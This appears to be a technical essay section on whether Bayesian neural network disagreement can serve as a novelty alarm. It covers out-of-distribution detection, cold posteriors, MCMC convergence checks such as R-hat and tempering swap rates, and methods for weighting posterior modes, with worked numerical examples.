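A disagreement trigger works if the plausible networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on novel ones. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this. They imagine a model with only two hypotheses, g and h, whose predictions differ on every input. The data come from g, over a limited range of inputs. If the two predictions differ by one standard deviation of the noise, 20 observations typically favour g by about 22,000 to 1. The uncertainty then nearly disappears, even far outside that range.

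A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so the question is which functions its prior favours. D'Angelo and Henning study this in a case where exact inference is possible. With a suitable prior, a Bayesian network whose hidden layers become infinitely wide turns into a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one noise-free observation at x₁, the variance that remains at another input x is

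k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

For the popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²)), this variance is 0 at x₁, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.9999 at 3ℓ. The uncertainty returns to its prior level away from the data, as a designer of a novelty alarm would want.

The kernel of a ReLU network doesn't behave this way. In the simplest case, a network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. Then k(10x₁, x₁) is 10 times k(x₁, x₁), and k(10x₁, 10x₁) is 100 times k(x₁, x₁). A single observation at x₁ therefore leaves a variance of 100k(x₁, x₁) − 100k(x₁, x₁) = 0 at 10x₁, even though the two inputs are far apart.

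In a classifier, the uncertainty can even fall with distance from the training data. Suppose two sampled networks give log-odds of 1 and 2 that an image shows a cat, or probabilities of 73% and 88%. The mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is 0.018 nats. For an image ten times as bright, the log-odds are 10 and 20, both networks are almost certain, and the mutual information is 0.00002 nats. Biases weaken this effect, but they matter less as the input grows.

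D'Angelo and Henning also ran HMC on finite-width networks with two-dimensional data. The pattern of uncertainty already resembled the infinite-width case at moderate widths. Networks with a cosine activation function behaved much like the RBF kernel, so the choice of architecture alone can determine whether uncertainty rises away from the data. They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 images of digits and found an image of clothing with lower uncertainty than one of the test digits. They picked the most extreme pair, so this shows that the uncertainty scores for digits and clothing overlap, but not how often.

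*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also found none of the expected increase in uncertainty in regions held out of training. The model was a ReLU network of width 200 sampled with HMC, and its average prediction was still accurate in some of those regions.

Part of the disagreement is about what an alarm should detect. D'Angelo and Henning call an input novel if it is improbable under the distribution of training inputs, but a safety trigger needs to fire when the answer may be wrong. In one of their examples, with data from a periodic function, a kernel that assumes repetition had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. The periodic kernel also stayed confident far beyond the data. That confidence is justified if the function keeps repeating, in which case an alarm would be false. But the exact posterior would be just as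 confident if the function stopped repeating outside the training range, and the training data couldn't reveal the mistake. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee for worst-case triggers has a similar weakness because it requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered.

### Better priors

A better prior helps in some cases. For weights that the training data don't determine, Izmailov and colleagues propose a first-layer prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. A pixel that never changes has zero variance in Σ, so its weight has a prior variance of only ε and stays close to zero. With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with ensembles on corrupted digits and photographs. But the prior alone did little for a convolutional network on digits, and on photographs with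 altered contrast the Bayesian network was still less accurate than a single trained network.

This prior makes predictions more robust, but it may also make the alarm less sensitive. If every sampled network ignores the edge pixels, the networks don't disagree when those pixels light up, even if they show something the system should hand over to a person.

Another approach puts the prior directly on functions, for example by requiring high uncertainty away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning object that these methods enforce the requirement only on a chosen set of inputs, and nobody knows in advance which novel inputs will arrive. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses one such method, with 256 points spread over the box that encloses the training inputs. That may be enough for a problem with a few input variables, but 256 points would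 cover almost none of the 3,072-dimensional box needed for CIFAR-10 photographs. An input outside the box would have none of these points near it.

More recent proposals try to avoid specifying the prior by hand, which *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) calls "fiendishly difficult". It learns the prior from related tasks instead, so the result depends on how well those tasks represent the novelty the system will meet. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the prior depend on the new input, so that uncertainty rises far from the training data, and reports better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods. The posterior and its mode weights can then change from one input to the next, so an MCMC user would have to reweight samples drawn in advance.

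Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspect that Bayesian methods were worse at detecting out-of-distribution data simply because they had not trained on examples of it, as the best non-Bayesian detectors do. Adding such examples means giving up the hope that disagreement between sampled networks would reveal unfamiliar inputs without anyone having to anticipate them.

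### Bayesian scores against simpler ones

Some newer experiments do favour Bayesian scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared Bayesian scores with scores from ordinary networks when training data were scarce. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four kinds of novel image.

| Score | Digits, 1,000 training images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images |
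|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Entropy of the average prediction, Bayesian | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information, Bayesian | 0.904 | 0.687 |
| Best Bayesian score | 0.938 | 0.926 |

On digits, the advantage is large for both Bayesian entropy and mutual information. Some of it may arise because the Bayesian network was also more accurate on ordinary digits (95.2% against 88.3%). On photographs, the advantage of Bayesian entropy almost disappears, and mutual information, the purest measure of disagreement in the table, does far worse than the entropy of one ordinary network. Raina and Schmah blame the prior. For photographs, they used an independent bell curve for each weight, based on a pre-trained network, while for digits they used a more flexible mixture of two bell curves.

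These results are good evidence that Bayesian averaging can help, but they don't test exact posteriors. Raina and Schmah approximated the posterior with an independent bell curve for each weight, which can't represent several modes. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC and found that Bayesian networks can be less accurate than ordinary ones when training data are scarce, because a small dataset leaves more directions undetermined.

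Work from October 2026 is similarly mixed. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) tested Bayesian networks for time series on data from eight domains. Overall, epistemic uncertainty rose with distance from the training data, but some datasets scored lower than nearer ones. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compared nine methods for scoring sleep recordings and described it as unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging makes predictions systematically more reliable under shift.

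### The cold posterior dispute

The exact posterior may also predict poorly on familiar data. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier at different temperatures. At T = 1, which gives the ordinary posterior, the sampled networks together predicted worse than a single trained network. Accuracy and likelihood improved markedly below T = 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 was better than T = 1. A film-review classifier did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2. Lowering the temperature to T amounts to counting every training example 1/T times and sharpening the prior to match, so at T = 0.01 each image counts 100 times.

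Wenzel and colleagues suggested that the sampler, the prior or the likelihood could cause the effect. When they generated artificial data from the prior, T = 1 worked best, as theory predicts for a correct model. The HMC study later traced most of the effect to data augmentation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect can persist when researchers treat augmentation in a principled Bayesian way, as Cheng and colleagues note.

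Another explanation is that the standard likelihood undercounts the evidence in image labels, because people often drop ambiguous pictures when they build a dataset. If a photograph is included only when three people agree on its label, that label carries roughly as much evidence as three separate labels, but the likelihood counts it once. Sharpening partly corrects for this.

In the newest work, Cheng and colleagues attribute more of the benefit of cooling to approximate inference. They compared seven approximations on three image datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Changing from one simple family of priors to another made little difference. Cooling helped markedly when they approximated the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and less for ensembles of networks trained to stay apart. None of the seven methods was MCMC, so the comparison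 doesn't establish whether the same holds for tempered samplers. In earlier MCMC experiments, heavier-tailed priors reduced the benefit of cooling.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) explains why independent bell curves benefit from cooling, and its result is a warning for anyone who tunes a trigger. Suppose a linear model takes the two pixels that always have equal brightness in training, and the prior variance is 1 in every direction. The data cut the exact predictive variance to 1/99 for inputs in which the pixels match, but leave it at 1 for inputs in which they have opposite values. The best approximation with independent bell curves has a variance of 1/50 in both cases, which is about twice the exact value on familiar inputs and 50 times too low on novel ones.

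Cooling multiplies this variance by T. A user who tunes the temperature on familiar data would choose T = 0.51, which gives the right variance there. On the novel inputs, the variance would then be only about 1% of the correct value, and the correct variance there would require T = 50. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression data, where the best match to the exact posterior needed T below 1 on familiar inputs and a higher T, often above 1, on novel ones.

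Izmailov and colleagues used HMC, which doesn't have this approximation error, to test T = 0.01 on corrupted images. This temperature helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with other corruptions and made little difference on average.

### What a cold posterior means for a trigger

If the deployed system uses a cold posterior, its sampler should reproduce the cold posterior's mode weights. Suppose the background and shape modes have equal volumes and mode weights of 60% and 40% at T = 1. The mutual information for the cow on the beach is then 0.48 nats, and the trigger fires. At T = 0.1, the ratio of the mode weights rises from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the shape mode's weight falls to 1.7%. The mutual information falls to 0.04 nats, and the trigger stays off even though the sampling is perfect. Disagreement within each mode shrinks too, since the variance of the network weights in a bowl-shaped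 mode is proportional to T. A threshold chosen for the ordinary posterior therefore can't be relied on for the cold one.

Cooling also shifts probability from wide modes to narrow ones, the reverse of tempering. In the earlier example of two equally probable modes in 20 dimensions with a twofold difference in width, the wide mode holds 99.9% of the flattened posterior at β = 0.5, but only about a millionth of the cold one at T = 0.5. A tempered sampler for the cold posterior would therefore have to draw nearly all its samples from a mode that its hotter chains almost never visit.

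Cooling the posterior also raises its effective barriers. At T = 0.1, an energy barrier of 50 units acts like one of 500, which lowers the relative density at the pass to 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. With the spacing in Zhou's theorem, extending the temperature range from T = 1 down to T = 0.1 would take about 2,300 more chains for a network with a million weights. If the posterior is so cold that one mode holds practically all the probability, a chain that starts in that mode has nearly the right mode weights without ever crossing a barrier, but finding the mode is then a hard optimisation problem.

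Users may not know that their posterior is cold. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used MCMC at low temperatures, and in two of them the cooling began as an accident in the code.

The right mode weights also depend on what causes the cold posterior effect. If curated labels carry more evidence than the standard likelihood allows, a sharpened posterior and its mode weights are closer to the truth. If cooling only compensates for a crude approximation, the ordinary posterior is still the right target, especially on novel inputs.

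## How can one tell whether the modes were counted correctly?

Whichever posterior a user chooses, no standard check can confirm that a sampler has weighted its modes correctly, though several can detect errors. Most of these look for disagreement between runs or a blockage between temperatures, so they miss errors that all the runs share.

### Comparing chains with R̂

R̂, the statistic from the HMC reference run, needs several chains and a quantity to follow, such as the probability of "cow" that each sampled network gives to a photograph. Let W be the average variance of this quantity within a chain, and B the variance of the chains' averages. In the form used by Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) in *Nested R̂*,

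R̂ = √(1 + B/W)

Users originally took values up to 1.1 as a sign that the chains agree, but recent advice is 1.01 or lower.

Suppose four chains are run on the posterior from the cow example, where each of the two modes has half of the probability. The modes disagree about the cow on the beach (0.05 against 0.95) and nearly agree about the cow on grass (0.95 against 0.94). Suppose also that predictions within a mode have a standard deviation of 0.02 and that no chain leaves the mode where it starts.

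| Chains in the background mode | Chains in the shape mode | R̂, cow on grass | R̂, cow on the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.03 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.04 | 26.0 |

If all four chains start in the background mode, R̂ looks perfect on both photographs, although the chains miss half of the posterior. If one chain is in the shape mode, R̂ reveals the problem on the beach photograph but stays well below 1.1 on the familiar one. If a random start leads to the shape mode only 5% of the time, all four chains miss it 81% of the time.

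R̂ can detect slow mixing even when all chains start in the same mode, provided enough of them cross to another. In the earlier example, where 1,000 chains all started in mode A and ran for 100 steps, R̂ for the share of time in A would be about 1.7. With only four such chains, there is a two-thirds chance that none crosses, in which case R̂ would miss the slow mixing.

Comparing chains also doesn't reveal a bias they all share. In Wang and colleagues' test of cyclical MCMC, several long runs would all give the same wrong mode weight of 0.87, and R̂ would be close to 1.

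### Nested R̂ for many short chains

Modern processors can run thousands of chains at once, so each chain can be short. R̂ may then stay high even after the chains no longer depend on their starting points, because the average of a short chain is noisy. If each chain is equivalent to five independent draws, R̂ levels off at about √(1 + 1/5), or 1.10, however well the chains have mixed.

Margossian and colleagues separate two sources of variance in a chain's average. One is the starting point, whose influence fades as the chain mixes. The other is ordinary sampling noise, which remains after perfect mixing. To reduce the noise, they run the chains in groups called superchains. The M chains of a superchain start at the same point and then move independently, and nested R̂ compares the averages of the superchains. Grouping divides the noise by M but leaves the effect of the starting point unchanged.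 With one draw per chain, their criterion for convergence is

nested R̂ ≤ √(1 + 1/M + τ)

where τ is a small tolerance, such as 0.0001. For M = 128, the limit is 1.004.

Nested R̂ was tested on six distributions, using 2,048 chains in 16 superchains. One of the distributions had 100 dimensions and two well-separated modes of unequal weight. Each chain stayed in one mode, and nested R̂ correctly remained high.

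The check can still fail if all the superchains happen to start at points that lead to the same mode. Margossian and colleagues argue that when R̂ fails on distributions with several modes, the reason is often too few distinct starting points. They recommend between 8 and 256 starting points for 2,048 chains, and the choice greatly affects the chance of missing a rare mode. If 5% of starting points lead to a mode, a run with 8 starting points misses it 66% of the time, while a run with 256 misses it about twice in a million.

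### Weights or predictions?

R̂ computed on a network's weights can indicate a failure that doesn't affect the network's predictions. Two chains in different copies of the same mode make the same predictions, but their weights can differ enough to give a very high R̂.

In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) sampled a network with only nine parameters. For one weight, one chain settled near 8 and another near −8, and both stayed there for the rest of their 110,000 steps. A slightly larger network identified penguin species with 100% accuracy on test data, although R̂ for its parameters was 1.61.

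A low R̂ can be misleading too. In the same paper, R̂ was 1.0007 for a network that predicted diabetes, but each chain of 100,000 steps was equivalent to only about 93 independent draws. Papamarkou and colleagues therefore checked the effective sample size as well.

Averaging R̂ over a whole network can also hide early layers in which the chains never overlap. Sommer and colleagues found that weights in deeper layers varied more within each chain, which raises the within-chain variance W and lowers R̂. They propose cutting each chain into four pieces and computing R̂ across the pieces, layer by layer. This detects a chain that is still drifting but not one that has settled in a single mode.

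Computing R̂ on predictions avoids the problem of copies, but Sommer and colleagues also object that it penalises chains for finding different modes, and good uncertainty estimates need that variety. Sommer and Rügamer warn that such measures can promote "misleading homogeneity". A user who discards chains until the rest agree may remove the disagreement that a safety trigger relies on.

This is a good reason to keep chains that disagree. But a high R̂ on predictions still means that the number of samples in each mode depends on where the chains started, so the proportions are an unreliable estimate of the mode weights.

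R̂ also depends on the quantity it is computed for. Sommer and colleagues computed it for two measures of how well the same chains predicted test data. It was close to 1.1 for the size of the prediction errors but often considerably higher for the log-likelihood, which also reflects the predicted uncertainty. Sommer and Rügamer regard better convergence checks for Bayesian neural networks as an open problem.

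### Checking the trigger's own score

A more direct approach is to apply R̂ to the trigger's own score on a set of novel inputs, although this is a suggestion and not an established method. For a variance trigger with many chains, R̂² for the predictions is approximately the variance of all the samples together divided by the average variance within one chain. It therefore compares the trigger's score with the score a typical chain would give by itself. For a mutual information trigger, the user can compare these two scores directly.

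Suppose three chains are in the background mode and one is in the shape mode. For the cow on the beach, the four chains together give a mutual information of 0.39 nats, so a trigger with a threshold of 0.3 fires. Each chain alone gives less than 0.01 nats. Nearly all the disagreement is between chains, so its size depends on how many chains started in each mode.

The user can also leave out one chain at a time. Without the shape chain, the score drops below 0.01 nats and the trigger stays off, so the decision depends on where a single chain started. This check covers only the novel inputs the user thought to include, and chains that agree on those may disagree on others.

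### Swap rates and round trips

The simplest check specific to tempering is the swap rate, the share of proposed swaps between neighbouring chains that are accepted. A low rate shows that the temperatures are too far apart. But an average over all pairs can hide a pair that never swaps. If 19 pairs have a swap rate of 60% and one has a rate of zero, the average is 57%, yet no state can move between the coldest and hottest chains. *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022) recommends plotting each state's temperature level over time, which makes such a gap visible.

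Counting round trips tests the whole range of temperatures at once. Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering*, derive a formula for the alternating swap scheme described earlier. If r_i is the rejection rate of pair i, the average number of round trips completed per iteration, counting all chains, is

1 / (2 + 2 × sum of r_i/(1 − r_i))

They also define a communication barrier, which measures how hard it is to move states between the hottest and coldest levels. At inverse temperature β, draw two independent states and let U₁ and U₂ be their energies. The local barrier is

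λ(β) = ½ × average of |U₁ − U₂|

and the global barrier Λ is the integral of λ(β) over the range of temperatures. (In their setup, the hottest level is the prior and U is the negative log-likelihood.)

When the temperatures are closely spaced, the rejection rates of all the pairs add up to about Λ, however many pairs there are. Adding temperatures therefore divides the same total among more pairs, which raises the swap rate, but the round-trip rate can't rise above 1/(2 + 2Λ).

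In 17 test models, Λ ranged from 0.4 for a small artificial distribution to 88 for a model of cancer evolution with 192,765 variables. With Λ = 88, even an ideal sampler completes only one round trip every 178 iterations. If the measured rate is far below the limit, the chains may be exploring too slowly between swaps. The round-trip rate is also a reasonable guide to efficiency. In tests on a small model of magnetism, it had a correlation of 0.81 with the effective sample size, both measured per unit of computation.

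### Good swap rates with a missing mode

None of these measures shows whether the chains have found every mode. For a Gaussian mode with 100 weights, tempered from β = 0.1 to β = 1, the local barrier is about √(100/2π)/β, which integrates to Λ ≈ 9.2. With 93 chains, each pair rejects about 10% of its swaps. The formula predicts a round trip every 22 iterations, or about 45,000 in a run of a million iterations.

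If we add a distant second mode that is half as wide and holds half of the posterior probability at β = 1, its share at β = 0.5 is only about 10⁻¹⁵. Chains that start in the wider mode will therefore almost certainly never find it. The swap rule uses only the energies of states that the chains have reached, so the swap rate is still 90%, there are still about 45,000 round trips, and Λ is still estimated at 9.2.

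Syed and colleagues report that in four examples with several modes, a single chain without tempering mixed well in its energy but poorly in the variables themselves. This helps their theory, which assumes only that the energies mix quickly between swaps. But it also means that energy-based measures can look good while the chain remains in one mode.

Papers differ on what these measures show. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) treats a high round-trip rate as a sign that the sampler explores the target distribution effectively. *Parallel Tempering on Optimized Paths* (2021) describes the rate only as a measure of communication efficiency. The example of the narrow mode supports the second reading. *Accelerating MCMC Algorithms* (2018) similarly warns that swap rates can be "very misleading" about movement between modes of different structure in high dimensions.

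The swap rate is even less informative in the image experiments by Deng and colleagues, because their algorithm adjusts its swap rule to reach a chosen rate.

### Starting in different known modes

A stronger test is to start separate runs in different known modes and compare the share of time each run spends in each mode. If the sampler mixes well, these shares don't depend on the starting mode. With tempering, every temperature level of a run should start in the same mode.

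In the earlier example of a chain that switches between two equal modes, chains that start in A spend an average of 72% of their first 1,000 steps in A, while chains that start in B spend 28% there. Over the first 10,000 steps, the averages are 52% and 48%, but individual chains still vary so much that detecting the difference reliably would take about 70 chains from each mode. Over the first 100,000 steps, the averages are practically equal.

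This test would expose the narrow mode in the tempering example if the user knew that the mode existed. A run started in the wide mode would never visit the narrow one, while a run started in the narrow mode would stay there for a very long time.

Separate training runs can supply the starting points. A user can group networks into modes by their predictions on many kinds of input, since grouping by weights would count copies as different modes. Grouping by predictions would still merge modes that differ only on inputs not tested. Agreement between sampler runs from different starting points also doesn't rule out bias. The cyclical sampler gets so hot in each cycle that its starting point no longer affects the result, so it would give about 0.87 from either mode.

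### Comparing normalising constants

Tempering also provides an estimate of p(D), the normalising constant in Bayes' rule. Syed and colleagues describe the standard method, thermodynamic integration. If the hottest level is the prior and β multiplies only the log-likelihood,

ln p(D) = integral from β = 0 to β = 1 of the average log-likelihood at β

Each run can estimate the averages from its own samples. If the estimates differ by more than their expected error, the runs have probably explored different regions.

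A run that misses a narrow mode holding a share w of the posterior probability underestimates ln p(D) by about −ln(1 − w). The error is 0.69 if the mode holds half of the probability but only 0.05 if it holds 5%. With 1,000 independent samples at each temperature, the Gaussian example with 100 weights and 93 chains has a standard error of about 0.05 over the range from β = 0.1 to β = 1, so a difference of 0.69 between two runs would be obvious. With a million weights and the 2,300 temperatures discussed earlier, the standard error is about 1.1, and the same difference could not be distinguished from sampling error.

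Low variance across runs is weaker evidence that the modes were counted correctly than high variance is that they were not. If every run misses the same mode, the estimates can agree closely and all be too low.

### Modes that no run has visited

Suppose two posteriors have the same prior and likelihood except in one small region, where the second has a narrow peak that holds 99% of its probability. MCMC uses only the values and gradients at the points it evaluates. If a run never evaluates a point in that region, it therefore produces the same samples from both posteriors, given the same random numbers. R̂, the swap rates, the round trips and the estimate of p(D) are also identical, so the user cannot work out from the run which posterior was sampled.

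A failed check can therefore prove more than a passed one. *A large deviations analysis of certain qualitative properties of parallel tempering* (2016) gives a rigorous example for infinite swapping, the limit in which chains at different temperatures try to swap infinitely often. Every assignment of temperatures to chains must receive an equal share of the time in the long run, so a sampler whose shares are still unequal after a long run has not converged, though one with equal shares may not have converged either.

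If 100 training runs from independent starts all end in known modes, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such runs would end anywhere else. This bound covers only how often training reaches other modes, so a narrow mode that training almost never reaches could still hold half of the posterior probability.

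## What can be done when the mode weights cannot be trusted?

A user who doubts the mode weights can estimate them with a better method, replace them with weights chosen to predict well, or change the trigger so it depends less on them. Researchers have confirmed the better estimates only on test problems with at most 100 dimensions, so for a deep network, changing the trigger is more practical.

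### Tempering that preserves the mode weights

Ordinary tempering loses a narrow mode because it lowers the mode's tall peak without making up for its small volume. Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal (2018), in *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering*, avoid this by flattening each mode relative to its own peak. If U_k is the lowest energy in mode k, the density in that mode at inverse temperature β becomes proportional to

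exp(−U_k) × exp(−β(U(θ) − U_k))

Each mode's peak now has the same height at every temperature. Flattening multiplies the volume of a Gaussian mode by β^(−d/2) regardless of its width, so all the modes grow by the same factor and keep their shares of the probability. In the 20-dimensional example with a twofold difference in width, the narrow mode would still hold half the probability at β = 0.5, instead of 0.1%.

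At β = 1, the formula gives the ordinary posterior. A rough adjustment can therefore slow the sampler, but it doesn't change the mode weights the sampler would reach in a very long run.

The user needs a list of the modes in advance, with the lowest energy and the curvature matrix at each one. The sampler uses this list to decide which mode a point belongs to. The boundaries between modes shift with temperature because a narrow mode spreads into its surroundings as it heats up. Tawn and colleagues concede that this list is a strong requirement, but they argue that someone who can't find the modes has little hope of estimating their weights.

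One test of weight-preserving tempering used two Gaussian modes in ten dimensions. The first held 20% of the probability and was three times as wide as the second, which held 80%. Ordinary simulated tempering stayed in the wide mode for the whole run. At β = 0.32, the second of seven temperatures, the narrow mode's share of the probability had already fallen to about 0.09%. Between 17% and 23% of the temperature changes succeeded, close to the 23.4% that theory recommends, so the acceptance rates did not reveal the failure. With weight-preserving targets, the chain visited both modes, but these targets used the exact formula for the two Gaussians, and nobody has such a formula for a real posterior.

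The practical version, which works from the list of modes, did well on four skewed modes in five dimensions. Each mode held 25% of the probability, and two were three times as wide as the others. Over ten runs, ordinary parallel tempering gave estimates of one narrow mode's weight that ranged from 0.10 to 0.51. The adjusted version's estimates were between 0.22 and 0.28, but it took about twice as long.

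Tawn and colleagues also prove that the number of steps needed to cross between modes can grow as slowly as d × (ln d)², where d is the number of dimensions. The proof assumes that the adjustment is exact, the chain mixes instantly inside each mode, and it chooses among the modes in the right proportions at the hottest temperature, where β must be around 1/d². For a network with a million weights, β would have to fall to 10⁻¹² through roughly 10,000 temperatures, and each curvature matrix would have 10¹² entries.

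### Weighting separate runs by their normalising constants

Sequential Monte Carlo, which carries a population of N networks through a series of tempered distributions, doesn't require a list of modes. Each run also produces an estimate of the normalising constant p(D):

Z = product over all stages j of the average of p(D | θ)^(β_j − β_(j−1))

where β_j is the power on the likelihood at stage j and the average is over the networks at the start of the stage. Liang and colleagues use these estimates to combine R separate runs. If f_r is the average prediction in run r, such as the probability of "cow", the combined prediction is

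(Z_1 f_1 + … + Z_R f_R) / (Z_1 + … + Z_R)

A plain average of the runs would be inconsistent, meaning it can converge to a wrong value as the number of runs grows. For example, suppose 90% of networks drawn from the prior fall in mode A and 10% in mode B, and the likelihood is nine times as high in B. The two modes then have equal posterior probability. Each run draws ten networks, resamples them in proportion to their likelihood, and never moves a network between modes.

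About 35% of the runs start with no network in B, so they give it a weight of zero. A plain average over the runs converges to a weight of 38% for B. Runs that start with more networks in B have a higher Z, so the weighted average counts them more and converges to the correct 50%. More generally, Z_r f_r and Z_r are each right on average, but their ratio f_r is not. Summing Z_r f_r and Z_r separately over the runs before dividing removes this bias as the number of runs grows.

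Liang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/(N × R). They assume that the likelihood stays within fixed positive limits and that the MCMC moves mix well at every temperature. The second assumption is doubtful when modes are far apart. The constant in the bound also becomes prohibitively large if the runs are too short.

The test with mode weights of 0.2 and 0.8 used two modes of equal width, which is the easy case for tempering. Sequential Monte Carlo converged with 16 HMC moves at each temperature, while HMC alone failed with up to 65,536 gradient steps.

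In high dimensions, the estimates of Z can vary so much that a few runs dominate. If the estimates of ln Z have a standard deviation of 3 across runs, a typical difference between two runs makes one count about 70 times as much as the other. Minibatches add a bias, because exponentiating a noisy estimate of the log-likelihood gives too large a value on average. A mode that no run reaches gets zero weight, however the runs are weighted.

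### Counting attempted crossings

A chain can supply information about mode weights without ever crossing between modes. Park (2026), in *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling*, divides the space into regions, ideally with one mode in each, and confines a separate chain to each region. When a chain tries to leave, the sampler records the attempt and keeps the chain where it is. These records give Q_AB, the probability per step that an unconfined chain in A would move to B. In the long run, the flows between two regions balance:

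w_A × Q_AB = w_B × Q_BA

If the chain in region A would cross to B in 0.1% of steps, and the chain in B would cross to A in 0.3%, then A holds 75% of the probability. With more regions, the mode weights w solve w = wQ, where Q is the matrix of crossing probabilities.

Attempts to cross between distant modes are too rare to count at β = 1, so Park combines the method with tempering. The sampler runs one chain for each combination of region and temperature, and also records attempted changes of temperature. A narrow mode therefore has its own chain even at temperatures where it holds almost none of the probability.

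Park compared this modular method with parallel tempering and sequential Monte Carlo on two Gaussian modes of equal weight, in up to 100 dimensions. When one mode had 1,000 times the volume of the other, both standard methods were extremely inaccurate in five or more dimensions, while the modular method's errors stayed low or moderate. In 100 dimensions, a mode only 7% wider than another has 1,000 times its volume. But Park gave the modular method the exact boundary between the modes, which a user with a neural network wouldn't know.

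A more realistic test used a regression with 30 coefficients. Two of the explanatory variables were identical, which produced two modes that by symmetry must each have a weight of 0.5. The method needed about 140 temperatures, and so about 280 chains. One of the 20 runs failed, giving one mode a weight above 1 and the other a negative weight. The other 19 runs gave an average weight of 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.07, more than twice the method's own error estimate.

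Park's method does not assume that modes are roughly elliptical, an assumption he regards as a weakness of weight-preserving tempering in high dimensions. But the user still has to find the modes, typically by following the gradient from many starting points, and then draw boundaries between them. In a neural network, the user would also have to account for the enormous number of copies of each mode when drawing those boundaries. Park leaves better scaling with dimension to future research.

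### Choosing weights for prediction

Stacking gives up on estimating the mode weights. Yao and colleagues run many chains that don't mix with each other and choose the combination that best predicts held-out data. If p_k(y_i | D₋ᵢ) is the probability that chain k gives to label i when that example is left out of the data, stacking chooses non-negative weights a_1 to a_K, which add up to one, to maximise

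sum over all examples i of ln[a_1 p_1(y_i | D₋ᵢ) + … + a_K p_K(y_i | D₋ᵢ)]

Rerunning every chain for each omitted example would take far too long, so Yao and colleagues reweight the existing samples by 1/p(y_i | θ). The number of chains that start in each mode is no longer a problem, because chains are weighted only by their predictions. Twenty chains in the same mode get no more combined weight than one would.

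Stacking can even predict better than the exact posterior if the model is wrong. Yao and colleagues drew 100 points from two equally likely Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped with very heavy tails, centred at 10 and −10. They then fitted a model that allows only one centre. An excess of only three points near 10 favours that centre by roughly 64 million to 1, so the posterior put almost all its probability on one mode and described half the data. Stacking gave that mode a weight of 0.52, which nearly reproduced the true distribution.

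Stacking has a weakness for safety triggers because it sets the weights using held-out data, which provide little information about novel inputs. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 photographs like the cow on grass. Background networks give each a 95% probability of "cow", shape networks give 94%, and the correct probability is 94.5%. Stacking chooses the weights that bring the combined probability as close as possible to the share of photographs labelled "cow". If 950 or more have that label, the background networks get all the weight, and if 940 or fewer do, the shape networks get it all. One of these outcomes occurs by chance in about 53% of validation sets. The trigger fires for the cow on the beach only if each group's weight is between 0.17 and 0.83, which happens in about 37% of validation sets.

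Ten labelled photographs of cows on beaches would solve this particular problem, because stacking would then give nearly all the weight to the shape networks, which classify such photographs correctly. But the user would have to know in advance to collect this kind of novel input.

### What equal weights give up

Deep ensembles, the usual choice, in effect weight each mode by how often training ends there. Sommer and Rügamer call them a strong and robust baseline, but say they validly approximate the posterior only in special cases.

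For the cow on the beach, an ensemble of ten networks fires the trigger if between two and eight of them rely on shape. If half of all training runs end in the shape mode, the trigger fires 98% of the time. If only 10% do, it fires 26% of the time, even though the mode holds half of the posterior probability in both cases. An advantage of equal weights is that sampling error cannot shrink a mode to almost nothing once a network has reached it, because each of the ten networks always has a weight of 10%.

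Equal weighting also counts bad networks as much as good ones. Yao and colleagues ran 50 HMC chains on a small network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 2s. When the starting weights were widely scattered, some chains got stuck in poor solutions, and equal weighting gave the worst predictions of the four methods they tried for combining the chains. Stacking did better than the best single chain. When all the chains started close to zero, they were practically identical, and the choice of weights made no difference.

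### Triggers that depend less on the weights

A worst-case trigger with a very small α barely depends on the mode weights. A single badly fitting mode can then make it block every action, so the user should at least exclude modes that predict familiar data poorly.

A less drastic option is to recompute the score for a range of mode weights and fire the trigger if any of the resulting scores passes the threshold. This takes little computation, since the networks' predictions stay the same. For the cow on the beach, the reported weight of 0.87 for the background mode gave a mutual information of 0.25 nats and no alarm. If the odds could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true weight lies between 0.77 and 0.93. At 0.77 the mutual information is 0.37 nats, so the trigger fires. For the cow on grass, no choice of weights raises the score above about 0.0002 nats. The extra alarms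 therefore occur only where the modes disagree.

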